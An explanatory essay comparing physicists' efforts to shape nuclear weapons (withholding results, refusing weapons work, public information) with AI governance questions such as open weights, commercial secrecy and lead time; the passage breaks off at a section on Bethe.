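# What nuclear history teaches about governing AI: refusal, codes of conduct and public information

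## How was nuclear technology built, and who came to govern it?

The nuclear analogy is the use of nuclear history, concepts or institutions to reason about artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that history concerns the physicists who made atomic weapons possible. From 1939 on, they tried to influence what became of the weapons by keeping results out of journals, declining weapons work, warning officials, informing the public, writing codes of conduct and arguing for international control. AI researchers have since tried most of these methods. People disagree about whether the earlier attempts are a good guide to the later ones, and the answer depends on details such as what a bomb consists of, who paid for it and who took charge of it afterwards.

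### Fission and fissile material

An atomic nucleus is a cluster of protons and neutrons. When a free neutron strikes certain kinds of heavy nucleus, the nucleus splits into two lighter ones, a process called fission. Fission releases a great deal of energy and one or more neutrons, which can split further nuclei and keep a chain reaction going.

Whether the reaction lasts depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. The other neutrons escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split. One fission leads to k fissions in the next round, k² in the round after that and kⁿ in the nth. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out; at 1, it runs at a steady rate; and above 1, it grows exponentially. If k is 2, about eighty rounds would split nearly every nucleus in a kilogram of suitable uranium, which in a bomb would take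 about a millionth of a second.

In March 1939, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, separate teams in Paris and at Columbia University in New York measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases and found enough for a chain reaction. Natural uranium made a chain reaction difficult, however, because it is a mix of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had suggested in February 1939 that slow neutrons split only one of them, uranium-235, and experiments confirmed this in 1940. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) says uranium-235 makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons.

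A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. One way to get it is to enrich uranium, which means raising the proportion of uranium-235. Uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 behave identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by little more than 1 percent. One method is to pump a uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, regards enrichment as the main barrier to building a uranium bomb.

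The alternative is plutonium, which occurs in nature only in traces. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron inside a reactor, it becomes plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, ordinary chemistry can separate them. But used reactor fuel is so radioactive that separating them requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

### Reactor and bomb

Nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons use the same reaction. A reactor releases the energy slowly, while a bomb releases it all at once, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear 101*.

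Reactor operators hold k at 1, usually by sliding rods of neutron-absorbing material in or out. A moderator such as water or graphite slows the neutrons. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, so a typical water-cooled reactor can run on fuel that is only 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235.

A bomb has to reach a k well above 1 and stay there for many rounds before the explosion blows the material apart. That leaves no time to slow the neutrons, so weapon designers rely on fast ones and on far purer material, typically 90 percent uranium-235 or more. They also need a critical mass, the amount at which neutrons cause new fissions as fast as they are lost. Physicists who assumed slow neutrons had expected a bomb to be impractically large. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb using fast neutrons in pure uranium-235 would need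 about 5 kilograms. The true figure is several times higher, but an aircraft can still carry that weight.

Civilian and military nuclear work overlap at two points. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can be reconfigured to make weapons material, and every ordinary uranium reactor produces some plutonium. Governments that wanted to spread nuclear power while keeping bombs scarce therefore came to depend on safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

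### An industrial project

Fission research began with little money. In March 1940 Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, émigré physicists at Columbia, tested graphite as a moderator with $6,000 from a government committee. By December 1941 another committee was recommending $400,000 for one method of separating isotopes. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost about $1.9 billion through the end of 1945, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). The complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, mostly enrichment plants, took 63 percent of that, and the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, took 21 percent. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer's staff designed the weapons, took 4 percent. Around 130,000 people worked on the project.

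Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was arguably more a feat of industrial production than of research. He explains the German failure the same way, arguing that German physicists were not so far behind in theory but Germany never got as far as an industrial programme. The percentages show where the money went, but the research was still necessary, since enriched uranium is not a weapon without a design. The expense matters a great deal to the question of who governs, however, because physicists in several countries understood the principle by 1940 but very few governments could pay for the plants. Whoever owned the plants controlled the supply of bombs.

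The main dates run as follows.

- December 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found that uranium under neutron bombardment yields much lighter elements, which Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained as fission.
- 1942: The US Army took charge of the bomb programme, which became the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves.
- 6 August 1945: An American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, three days before a plutonium bomb fell on Nagasaki.
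- 1 August 1946: President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created the US Atomic Energy Commission.
- August 1949: The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb.
- 1 November 1952: The United States tested the first full-scale hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off the fusion of hydrogen nuclei and which can be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima weapon.
- 29 July 1957: The International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and runs safeguards, came into legal existence when its Statute took effect, a date that the IAEA (2016) lists among its milestones.
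- 5 March 1970: The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, entered into force, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

In the United States, authority over nuclear technology passed from university physicists to the Army, and then to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission on 1 January 1947. The Commission owned the country's fissile material, and the law treated information about weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produced it. Congress opened the way to a private nuclear industry in 1954. *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* traces the Commission's twenty-eight years, which ended with a reorganisation in October 1974.

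Scientists mostly served as advisers. Exceptions included Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium, who chaired the Commission in the 1960s, as von Hippel notes in *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024). Oppenheimer's career was more typical. He was the government's leading technical adviser on nuclear weapons for five years, and his career ended in 1954, after he had recommended against the hydrogen bomb. Internationally, the Agency's inspectors and the Treaty set some limits on what governments may do with fissile material. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 191 states have joined.

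### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google). Each is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are called the model weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more.

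Developers start by giving a neural network's weights random values and gathering an enormous body of text, code and images. The network predicts the next fragment of a text (a "token", roughly a short word), a program measures the error, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text sensibly. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming where an automatic grader rewards success. Researchers choose the design, the mixture of data and the grading, and much of their work is running small experiments to find out which choices are worth using in a large training run.

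Compute, meaning both the amount of calculation and the chips that perform it, is usually the largest expense. A common rule of thumb is that the first stage of training takes six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token. Training a model with a trillion weights, all in use at every step, on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ operations, or 9 × 10²⁵. A data centre with 20,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would need about 52 days. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far less hardware than it took to train.

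An AI agent is a model run in a loop. A user gives it a goal, and the model proposes an action, such as a web search, a command to a computer or a change to a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, then the model proposes the next step, until the job is done or someone stops it. Unlike a chatbot, whose mistakes reach the world through a person who reads them, an agent can act on its own mistakes before anyone has seen them.

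Private companies do most AI development. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, hire the researchers, buy or rent the chips and decide when to release a model. Governments regulate, test and buy AI, but none owns the means of production the way the Atomic Energy Commission did in 1947. The people in AI who might refuse work, write rules or disclose risks are therefore mostly company employees and executives, who have to think about competitors and investors.

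### Three instruments and a test of influence

Refusal means declining on grounds of conscience, alone or with others, to do a kind of work. The best-known nuclear example is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who left Los Alamos in 1944. A code of conduct is a set of written rules that a profession or company adopts for itself, with or without penalties. Public information means facts about a technology's effects and risks that citizens and legislators can find and use.

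The US government itself was an early source of public information about the bomb. In August 1945 it released a book-length account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Groves, Oppenheimer and others had first checked the text for anything that might help a bomb-maker, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*. Smyth wrote *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* for engineers and scientists who could explain the bomb to everyone else. He did not expect the average citizen to follow the physics, but he believed that responsibility for the nation's policy "rests on its citizens". The book described in general terms how the United States had enriched uranium and produced plutonium. It concentrated on physics largely because the physics was not very secret. Wellerstein points out that it omitted the chemistry, the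 metallurgy and the engineering know-how, which were the hard part.

Anyone who claims that refusal, a code of conduct or public information worked has to show what changed, how the instrument caused the change, and what would probably have happened without it. Enthusiasts tend to overlook the last of these. For refusal, what would have happened depends on how easily a project can replace someone who leaves. A code may only describe what its signatories would have done anyway, and information may reach a public or officials who had already made up their minds.

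Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021) argue in *Once More Into the Breach* that physicists succeeded in changing American nuclear policy when the public was listening. They write that physicists' wartime efforts took place in secret and all failed, and that the successes came later. The cases they list fit this pattern. But the three are founders of a coalition that recruits physicists for arms-control advocacy, and a public that was already listening might have got its way without the physicists.

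In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson decided to deploy interceptors against incoming missiles, although his science advisers had told him that an opponent could easily counter the system and that the Soviet Union would respond by building more weapons. The Defense Department then chose sites for the nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of major cities, and residents protested. Two government advisers, Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, published the technical objections in *Scientific American*. According to von Hippel, the article made the issue accessible to members of Congress who had become interested because of the protests. Senate hearings followed, and Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break a tie to save funding for the first two sites. In 1972 the Nixon administration signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that, with a later protocol, limited each country to one site and 100 interceptors.

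Suburban protest made legislators pay attention to the interceptor system, and the physicists gave them reasons to oppose it. The physicists would probably have achieved little without the protests, since much the same arguments had failed in 1967, when advisers made them inside the government. Whether the protests would have succeeded without the physicists is less certain. The Nixon administration moved the interceptors away from the cities, which should have removed the residents' grievance, but opinion in Congress kept shifting against the system after the critics testified. This suggests that the technical arguments had some influence of their own, though von Hippel, himself an arms-control advocate, is not a neutral source on this point.

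## Can scientists slow a dangerous technology by withholding results?

Self-censorship, scientists' voluntary withholding of results from publication, was the first method physicists tried. Leo Szilard proposed it before physicists had any dangerous results to withhold. He thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, then patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that physicists should share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), British physicists responded coolly. They suspected Szilard of wanting to make money from the patent and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work.

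People who dismissed Szilard in 1935 had good reason to, given what was known then. In Katja Grace's 2014 *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian says that Szilard's patent assumed a nuclear process nobody had observed, and that people were perhaps right to see him as "kind of a crank". When fission was discovered, Szilard recognised it at once as the process he needed, because he had been looking for one for five years.

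### The appeal to Paris

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" He put the chance at about 10 percent and thought it was cautious to play it down, while Szilard thought it was cautious to assume a chain reaction would happen.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. He said that fission might release neutrons, which might lead to bombs, and that he would send a cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about his own fission experiments and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

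The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian émigré, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to have the journal hold the papers back, and Fermi deferred to the majority. He changed his mind when he heard about the French note, because he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the average number of neutrons per fission.

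At the end of March a friend of Halban's, Victor Weisskopf, cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Authors would submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was part of the plan, which left only the French to agree.

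Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, he might also lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news report had made it look as if the main result was already out in America. And like Fermi and Bohr, he thought a bomb was many years away. On 22 April *Nature* printed his group's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

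The British physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two scientists wrote to the War Office, which soon had a secret project. Weart says that Szilard's effort to withhold results came "within an inch of success" and then "failed disastrously".

Silence could not have contained the idea of a chain reaction. Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week of one another once they knew about fission, according to Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The measurement was harder, and Weart finds that only the Paris and Columbia groups were attempting it, so a pact to withhold results might have delayed the German and British programmes somewhat. But the pact needed everyone's consent, and such pacts become less likely to hold with each new member. If ten laboratories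 each independently have a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

### Censorship without a government

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to do something about secrecy, and suggested paying young physicists for the publications they gave up. In April 1940, an admiral at a committee meeting told the physicists that they could censor themselves.

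By then Szilard had withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, although he also used it as a threat. Albert Einstein warned in a letter, which an intermediary forwarded to President Roosevelt, that the paper would be published unless someone held it up. In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a more important paper. Turner had worked out that a reactor would produce plutonium, which nobody had yet discovered or named, and that plutonium should be fissionable.

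Before anyone could organise further, the *Physical Review* of 15 June published a report by two Berkeley scientists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson. They had produced neptunium, the intermediate element on Turner's route to plutonium, and hadn't noticed the connection with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the publication.

The protest helped Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council. He wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would circulate sensitive papers to the few people who needed them and publish them later with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Within weeks, the physicists controlled what American journals printed about fission, without government involvement. Glenn Seaborg's group discovered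 plutonium in December 1940 and sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war, as Jeremy Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

Breit's plan was much like the one Joliot had turned down, but the circumstances were different. France was collapsing, so the danger no longer seemed remote. Breit, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote to editors, who could stop a paper without its author's consent. Everyone he needed was in one country, where few now had to worry that a colleague would publish first.

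Even so, the blockade affected Germany less than it might seem. Weart thinks Turner's paper could have given German scientists an essential clue, but according to Ord they worked out the plutonium route themselves in July 1940. Soviet scientists could have read the Berkeley paper when it came out, but they used it only in 1943, after spies had told them about plutonium.

### The graphite measurement

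The best candidate for a secret that changed the war is a measurement that Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, made in spring 1940. They found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator with that property, so graphite would work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the dean in charge of physics at Columbia, took Szilard's side, and the result stayed secret.

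The German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement and, in January 1941, reported a value more than twice as high as Fermi's. Graphite was useless by that figure, so the German programme turned to heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen). Heavy water came mainly from one plant in Norway, and the programme never got enough. Weart suggests that the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed" if Fermi's result had been published.

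Later work makes this less likely. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) reports that Fermi and Bothe both used a wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, so neither man's absorption result is reliable. The purity of the available graphite seems to have mattered more. American manufacturers could make graphite from very pure petroleum coke, and Bothe was right that the graphite available in Germany was impractical for a reactor.

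Still, the Germans might have learned from Fermi's figure that purer graphite was worth looking for. Halban and Kowarski, who had escaped to England, made the same kind of overestimate as Bothe and learned of it from their American allies. But Ord reports that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and nobody in Germany appears to have noticed. Germany also never began the industrial effort that a bomb required. Secrecy probably deprived the German programme of a chance to correct its course, but there is little reason to think it would otherwise have produced a bomb by 1945.

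### Silence and spies

Withholding results can also reveal that scientists are working in secret. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had co-discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals for responses to his discovery and found none. The leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flerov concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940 and doesn't name Flerov. He isn't sure the United States could realistically have prevented it. Breit's committee did let harmless papers through, but that could hardly hide the absence of physicists who had gone to work in secret.

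Moscow had reports from spies as well as Flerov's letter. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British civil servant, had passed on a summary of the MAUD report, in which a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. By early 1942 several spies had reported that Britain, Germany and the United States were all working on one. The silence in the journals probably confirmed these reports.

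Wartime secrecy was far stricter than anything Breit had attempted, and it failed badly against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, joined the British programme in May 1941 and sent its secrets to Moscow. He arrived at Los Alamos with a British team in August 1944 and handed over very detailed information about the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. He confessed in 1950. Others at Los Alamos also passed on details of the bomb, including David Greenglass, a machinist, and Theodore Hall, a young physicist. The head of the Soviet programme noted in 1944 that his latest batch of documents came to about 3,000 pages. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and its recruiters found that money seldom persuaded physicists but appeals to the good of the world did.

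Ord reports a common estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme only one or two years. The Soviets still took four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb, because they had to obtain uranium and build reactors. Ord also argues that one of the most valuable secrets was that a bomb could be made. Governments had been reluctant to spend heavily on something that might fail, and Hiroshima showed that it could work. Once people know that something can be done, they can work out much of the detail themselves. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes a book on fission that a group of Pennsylvania physicists wrote in 1946. They said it contained nothing that any physicist couldn't work out from the Smyth Report and recent journals.

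### Two verdicts

Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, published a case study of Szilard in 2015, and Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published his study of the bomb's development in 2022. Both were looking for lessons about AI. Grace wanted to know whether Szilard had foreseen a disruptive technology and reduced its danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, listed her conclusions in *New report* (2015) and warned that nobody had separately vetted them. She found that the patent achieved nothing, but that Szilard got many sensitive results withheld and encouraged others to do the same. His efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways things might have gone. They may have made little difference in practice, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

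Ord is more sceptical about secrecy. He thinks spying will remain very effective for those who choose to use it. Secrets leaked even from guarded wartime laboratories, and he thinks they would be harder still to keep in peacetime or in a company.

Grace and Ord disagree less than they seem to. Grace was mainly asking about Germany, which seems to have learned little by spying, while Ord was drawing on the Soviet Union, which learned a great deal that way. Withholding publications can slow a rival who relies on journals, but it won't stop one with a source inside the laboratory. Ord concedes that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, especially communist sympathisers in the West. He suggests that people committed to open technology could play a similar part today.

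Wellerstein, by contrast, told Grace that Szilard's campaign mattered mainly for the institutions it started. Review by physicists grew into civilian government secrecy and then, by 1943, into military secrecy. The people who set up the early arrangements expected them to be temporary. Self-censorship therefore had a large effect, though hardly the one its supporters wanted, and many of them campaigned against official secrecy after the war.

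### From GPT-2 to unpublished methods

AI researchers had their own debate about withholding results in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The company held back the full version because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. It released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two young researchers from Brown University had already built and released a comparable model.

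The delay seems to have prevented little, partly because GPT-2 was cheap to imitate and partly because it wasn't very dangerous. The delay did get researchers thinking about publication. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, began asking authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. But AI has no equivalent of Breit's committee, and one would be difficult to create. Researchers usually post papers online before any editor has seen them, so nobody could stop publication by writing to a handful of journals.

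Companies already keep much of their AI research secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report withheld details of the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. In 1939, secrecy went against physicists' interests. Joliot and Fermi stood to lose credit or funding by keeping quiet, so Szilard considered compensating physicists and Breit promised that delayed papers would carry their proper dates. An AI company, by contrast, protects its profits by withholding a valuable method. Its secrecy is therefore poor evidence of restraint, since it would probably have withheld the method even if it were harmless. John Mark Hansen's Atlantic article, *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, likens private ownership of scientific ideas to the military secrecy that Manhattan Project scientists resented, because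 both hinder collaboration and keep knowledge from circulating. He also objects that private corporate decisions exclude the public from ethical choices about technology.

Commercial secrecy has also been fairly ineffective at keeping AI methods from competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model trained to reason at length before answering did much better at mathematics and programming, but it did not explain the training in detail. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar abilities, together with its weights and a paper describing the method. This could have happened without a leak, because competitors could see from OpenAI's product that the approach was worth the money, much as governments could see after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was.

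### Open weights and lead time

R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its weights. Open weights let outside researchers examine a model and check its developer's claims, and users don't have to depend on a few large companies. But the release is irreversible. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct a fault or cut off a user, but it can do neither for copies that others have downloaded. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to comply again. Even a limited release may become public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

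Open models have stayed close behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* found that the top closed model's lead over the top open model on a popular chatbot ranking fell from 8 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Developers can tune models to do well on familiar tests, so these figures may understate the gap. Still, a lag of months is much shorter than the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs.

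Ord argues that research on AI safety and control has to proceed alongside research on capability. Some people have suggested building more powerful AI first and working out how to control it shortly before it becomes generally intelligent. That plan requires the leading developer to be far enough ahead to stop and do the work. Judging by the history of the atomic bomb, Ord expects key ideas to leak within two months to two years, even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving the leader almost no time for safety work.

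His conclusion is sound, though his evidence concerns ideas, and ideas weren't enough to make a bomb. If a frontier model also needs a very large amount of compute, a developer whose method leaks may keep some of its lead while competitors assemble the chips. It loses that protection if the weights leak, because the thief gets the finished model, whereas Fuchs passed on only the design of the bomb. This is a reason to guard the weights of a dangerous model more closely than the papers about it. Deliberately publishing the weights also gives away the finished model.

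Secrecy can do harm even when it works. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the early attempts at international control of the bomb and argue that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's deliberations and destroy the trust that cooperation needs. The bomb's history has examples of both. When Britain sent the MAUD report to Washington in 1941, the head of the American uranium committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists, who hadn't yet understood that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons. Roosevelt later confined nuclear policy to a small high-level group, and his adviser Vannevar Bush told the atomic scientists not to discuss it. Ord calls that a large mistake, because the scientists were doing much of the best thinking about it. As for trust, Soviet intelligence discovered during the war that the United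 States and Britain were quietly buying up the world's uranium, which gave Moscow evidence that its allies were working against it.

An AI company could avoid some of this damage by publishing what a model can do, how it fails and what the safety tests found, without explaining how to build one. It could also give outside examiners access to more than it publishes. Breit's committee did something similar when it circulated sensitive papers to the physicists who needed them. But Breit and his colleagues weren't selling reactors, whereas AI companies sell the models they test. A company that decides which of its own results are too dangerous to publish can also withhold those that are merely embarrassing.

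## What did refusing to work on nuclear weapons achieve?

Physicists who couldn't keep a discovery secret could still decline to build weapons with it. Some left a weapons project, others announced publicly that they wouldn't help, and some refused as a group. A few refused only while they thought a weapon was unnecessary or impossible. Any of these refusals might deprive a project of labour it needs or change what other people think of it.

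### Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat came from Warsaw to Liverpool in 1939 for a year of research. He had already seen that fission might make a bomb possible, and he was afraid that Germany would build one. He told the historian Martin Sherwin that he spent months working out a justification for working on a bomb himself (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). He settled on deterrence, the idea that Hitler wouldn't use a bomb if Britain could retaliate with one. His old professor in Poland said he would not do such work himself, but that Rotblat had to follow his own conscience. Germany overran Poland within weeks, and Rotblat took a plan for bomb research to James Chadwick, the head of physics at Liverpool.

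Rotblat reached Los Alamos with Chadwick's British team in early 1944 and studied the gamma rays that accompany fission. His 1985 memoir, excerpted in *Rotblat Account*, describes a dinner that March at which General Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt that he was betraying an ally. Niels Bohr, who came to his room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, talked to him about the danger of a nuclear arms race after the war. Rotblat also saw how much money and labour the Americans were spending and doubted that Germany could match it.

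None of this was enough to make Rotblat leave. He told Sherwin that he decided to go because he heard from Chadwick in October 1944 that the Germans were not working on a bomb. A 2005 obituary in The New York Review of Books says the news came from an American intelligence mission that found German papers in Strasbourg. Allied troops didn't take Strasbourg until late November, so one of the dates or sources is probably wrong. But both versions say that Rotblat left because of the news about Germany. He had agreed to work on a bomb to deter Germany from using one, and the news removed that reason.

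When Chadwick passed on Rotblat's request to leave, the head of security at Los Alamos showed him a thick file alleging that Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a rule by meeting a woman in Santa Fe, though with Chadwick's permission. He could disprove the rest, because the agents had recorded dates and places that were easy to check. The security chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. According to the obituary, officials threatened to arrest him if he did. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box of his research notes and letters had disappeared on the train to New York, and he never got it back.

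Rotblat later asked why other scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany didn't leave too. From conversations before and long after he left, he concluded that the most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the first test. Some believed that ending the war with Japan quickly would save many American lives. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought all these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

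Chadwick also told Rotblat things that most people at Los Alamos didn't hear until later, and Rotblat felt unusually responsible because he believed he had started the British work. That explains why he left first, but not why no one followed him when Germany surrendered in May 1945. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

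His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the laboratory tested less than seven months later. He had no chance to influence his colleagues either, because he couldn't tell them why he was leaving. He did have influence after the war, when he moved into medical physics, organised a travelling exhibition on atomic energy and helped to found the Pugwash conferences of scientists.

### Wiener's open letter

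Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was free to give his reasons. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a paper he had written during the war, to help with work on guided missiles, Wiener refused. The Atlantic published his reply as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, giving out scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent. He thought that the only practical use of guided missiles was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that they would do nothing to protect Americans. Someone who believed in deterrence would dispute the second claim. He also thought the atomic scientists had put unlimited power into the hands of the people they trusted least.

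Wiener knowingly censored his own work, but he objected to "a censorship in which I do not participate", meaning the military's restrictions on what scientists could tell one another.

He knew he couldn't keep the paper from the company. It belonged to a government organisation, and anyone who made enough effort could get a copy, so he could "only protest pro forma". He wanted to make other scientists think about what they would do in his place. In the same month he cancelled a talk at a symposium on calculating machines because the military was paying for it. The cancellation made national news, according to Strand's *The 'Rebellious Scientist' Who Inspired Kurt Vonnegut*. Vonnegut later wrote a story about a scientist who refuses to help the military.

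Critics attacked Wiener's refusal as futile. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, an article for a Trotskyist newspaper, called it honourable but of limited use, and admitted that people with lower moral standards had better logic than Wiener. There is no sign that his letter delayed a missile, but he had never claimed that it would, and he got the publicity he wanted.

### How many refusals would it take?

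The usual argument against refusing is that someone else will do the work. The strength of this argument depends on replaceability, meaning how easily a project can fill the place of someone who refuses or leaves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people can do a piece of weapons work and the project needs 60 of them. If 20 refuse, the project can still find its 60 among the remaining 80, but if 50 refuse, it is 10 people short and stops. It takes at least 41 refusals to stop this project. In general, if N people can do the work and the project needs M, it stops when more than N − M refuse.

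One person's refusal is decisive only if exactly 40 of the other 99 also refuse. If each independently has a 40 percent chance of refusing, the probability of that is about 8 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, the probability is less than one in a trillion. A scientist who expects few colleagues to refuse can therefore be nearly certain that refusing won't stop the project, and if everyone reasons this way, almost nobody refuses.

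The result is different when some of the people are irreplaceable. Suppose only three of the 100 can design an essential part, and the project needs at least one of them. If all three refuse, the project cannot go ahead, while 40 refusals by other people achieve nothing.

Real projects don't usually have such a sharp threshold. A project with 50 workers instead of 60 may take a fifth longer. Its managers can also raise salaries or train more people to do the work. On the other hand, someone who hears that a respected colleague has refused may do the same, which is the main way one refusal could lead to 41. This can't happen if the first person has to leave under a false pretext, as Rotblat did.

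Timing also matters, because a scientist who leaves late has already handed over most of what the project needed. The Scientist's *So They Say* describes Peter Hagelstein, who resigned from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1980s, as the architect of the X-ray laser that inspired President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Few people could have been harder to replace when he first worked on the laser, but by the time he resigned, his colleagues had his ideas and could carry on without him.

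### Bethe's reversal

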